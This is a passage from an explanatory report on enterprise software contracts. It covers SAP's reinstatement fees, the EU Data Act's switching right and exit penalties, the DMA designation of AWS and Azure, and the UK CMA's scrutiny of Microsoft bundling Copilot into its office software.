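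OpenAI waived its seat fee for US federal agencies in its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). At list price, the waiver would be worth $180,000 a year to an agency with 1,000 users, but the actual saving is smaller because few agencies would have bought a seat for everyone at that price.

SAP's customers have the clearest gain. SAP used to charge customers who left its support service and later came back, sometimes as much as if they had never left. A customer that paid €100,000 a year for support and stayed away for three years might have owed €300,000. SAP (2026) now waives its reinstatement fee for everyone and caps the payment for the missed years. Forrester's *SAP’s EU Settlement Shifts ERP Customer Leverage* warns customers that the settlement matters even though SAP was not fined. Customers can now try a cheaper support company at much less risk, but they gained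 this through a regulator rather than by bargaining.

An auditor could measure what a cap saves by comparing renewal prices at similar public bodies with and without one. Axon's contract makes its prices confidential as far as the law allows, which makes that comparison harder.

### The right to switch in EU law

The EU's Data Act lets customers in Europe leave long contracts early, a right that many could not have negotiated. The right has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers most software that vendors host. Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a customer can start moving to another provider, or to its own machines, with no more than two months' notice. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, this right overrides any minimum term, even in contracts signed before the Act applied.

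The Act also lets a provider charge a departing customer only the direct cost of the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. Taylor Wessing reports that some providers dropped their exit fees well before the deadline. Contracts must also give customers a period to retrieve their data, after which the provider erases it, according to the text of Article 25 published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

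However, a provider may charge a penalty for ending a fixed term early if it told the customer about the penalty before they signed. Suppose the company in the example had a three-year contract and left after one year. Without the Act, it would owe $960,000 for the remaining two years. Under the Act, it would owe $48,000 if the penalty only takes back the discount it received for committing to three years. If the penalty equals all the remaining fees, the company would still owe $960,000, and the right to switch would save it nothing.

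Taylor Wessing says the EU Data Act has no detailed rules on how the right to switch providers applies to prepaid and discounted contracts. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* points out that Article 23 bars commercial and contractual obstacles to switching. A penalty equal to all the remaining fees looks like such an obstacle, but it is unclear how large a penalty can be before it becomes one. The firm also discusses the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, so customers should check the current text before relying on the Act.

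Point Nine's *The Right to Switch under the EU Data Act*, written by an investor in software companies, objects that the Act overrides terms that two businesses knowingly negotiated. A vendor may have cut its price because the customer agreed to stay for three years. The complaint is reasonable, and a penalty that recovers the discount seems a reasonable answer. Vendors may also offer European customers smaller discounts for long contracts, in which case customers who never planned to leave would pay more for the right to do so.

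The Act does little for a customer that wants to keep its office software but refuse the AI. It lets the customer leave a service, but AI bundled into a package probably isn't a separate service. The Act affects bundling indirectly, because a vendor that raises the price too far can now lose the customer within months instead of years.

### Competition inquiries

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra obligations on very large platforms (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The companies have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered through their clouds, and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't (Kirkwood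 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). The Commission is still investigating whether the law suits cloud services. The decision covers Azure but not Microsoft's office packages, so it doesn't require Microsoft to sell Office without AI.

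Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, which would cover its office programs, security software, Windows and databases (Woollacott, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The CMA plans to examine how Microsoft bundles these products, whether customers can freely choose their AI tools, and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms. It has also commissioned research on whether British customers can realistically switch (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026).

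The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Designation would not change any contract by itself. The CMA could then impose "conduct requirements", which are legal obligations written for one company, according to *Getting down to business* by the law firm Macfarlanes.

Some customers who responded to the CMA could never have negotiated such terms themselves. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes responses ranging from a parish council's to one about a £60m public sector bill. If £1,100 is at stake, a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost the council more than it could save.

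For a customer that small, the Teams remedy is an obvious model. Microsoft would have to offer a package without the AI, priced at least a set amount below the one that includes it. But the CMA would have to choose that amount without a separate price for Copilot Chat, which comes only with a subscription. Regulators had a starting price for Teams because Microsoft sold it separately, and the $30 Copilot module also has its own price.
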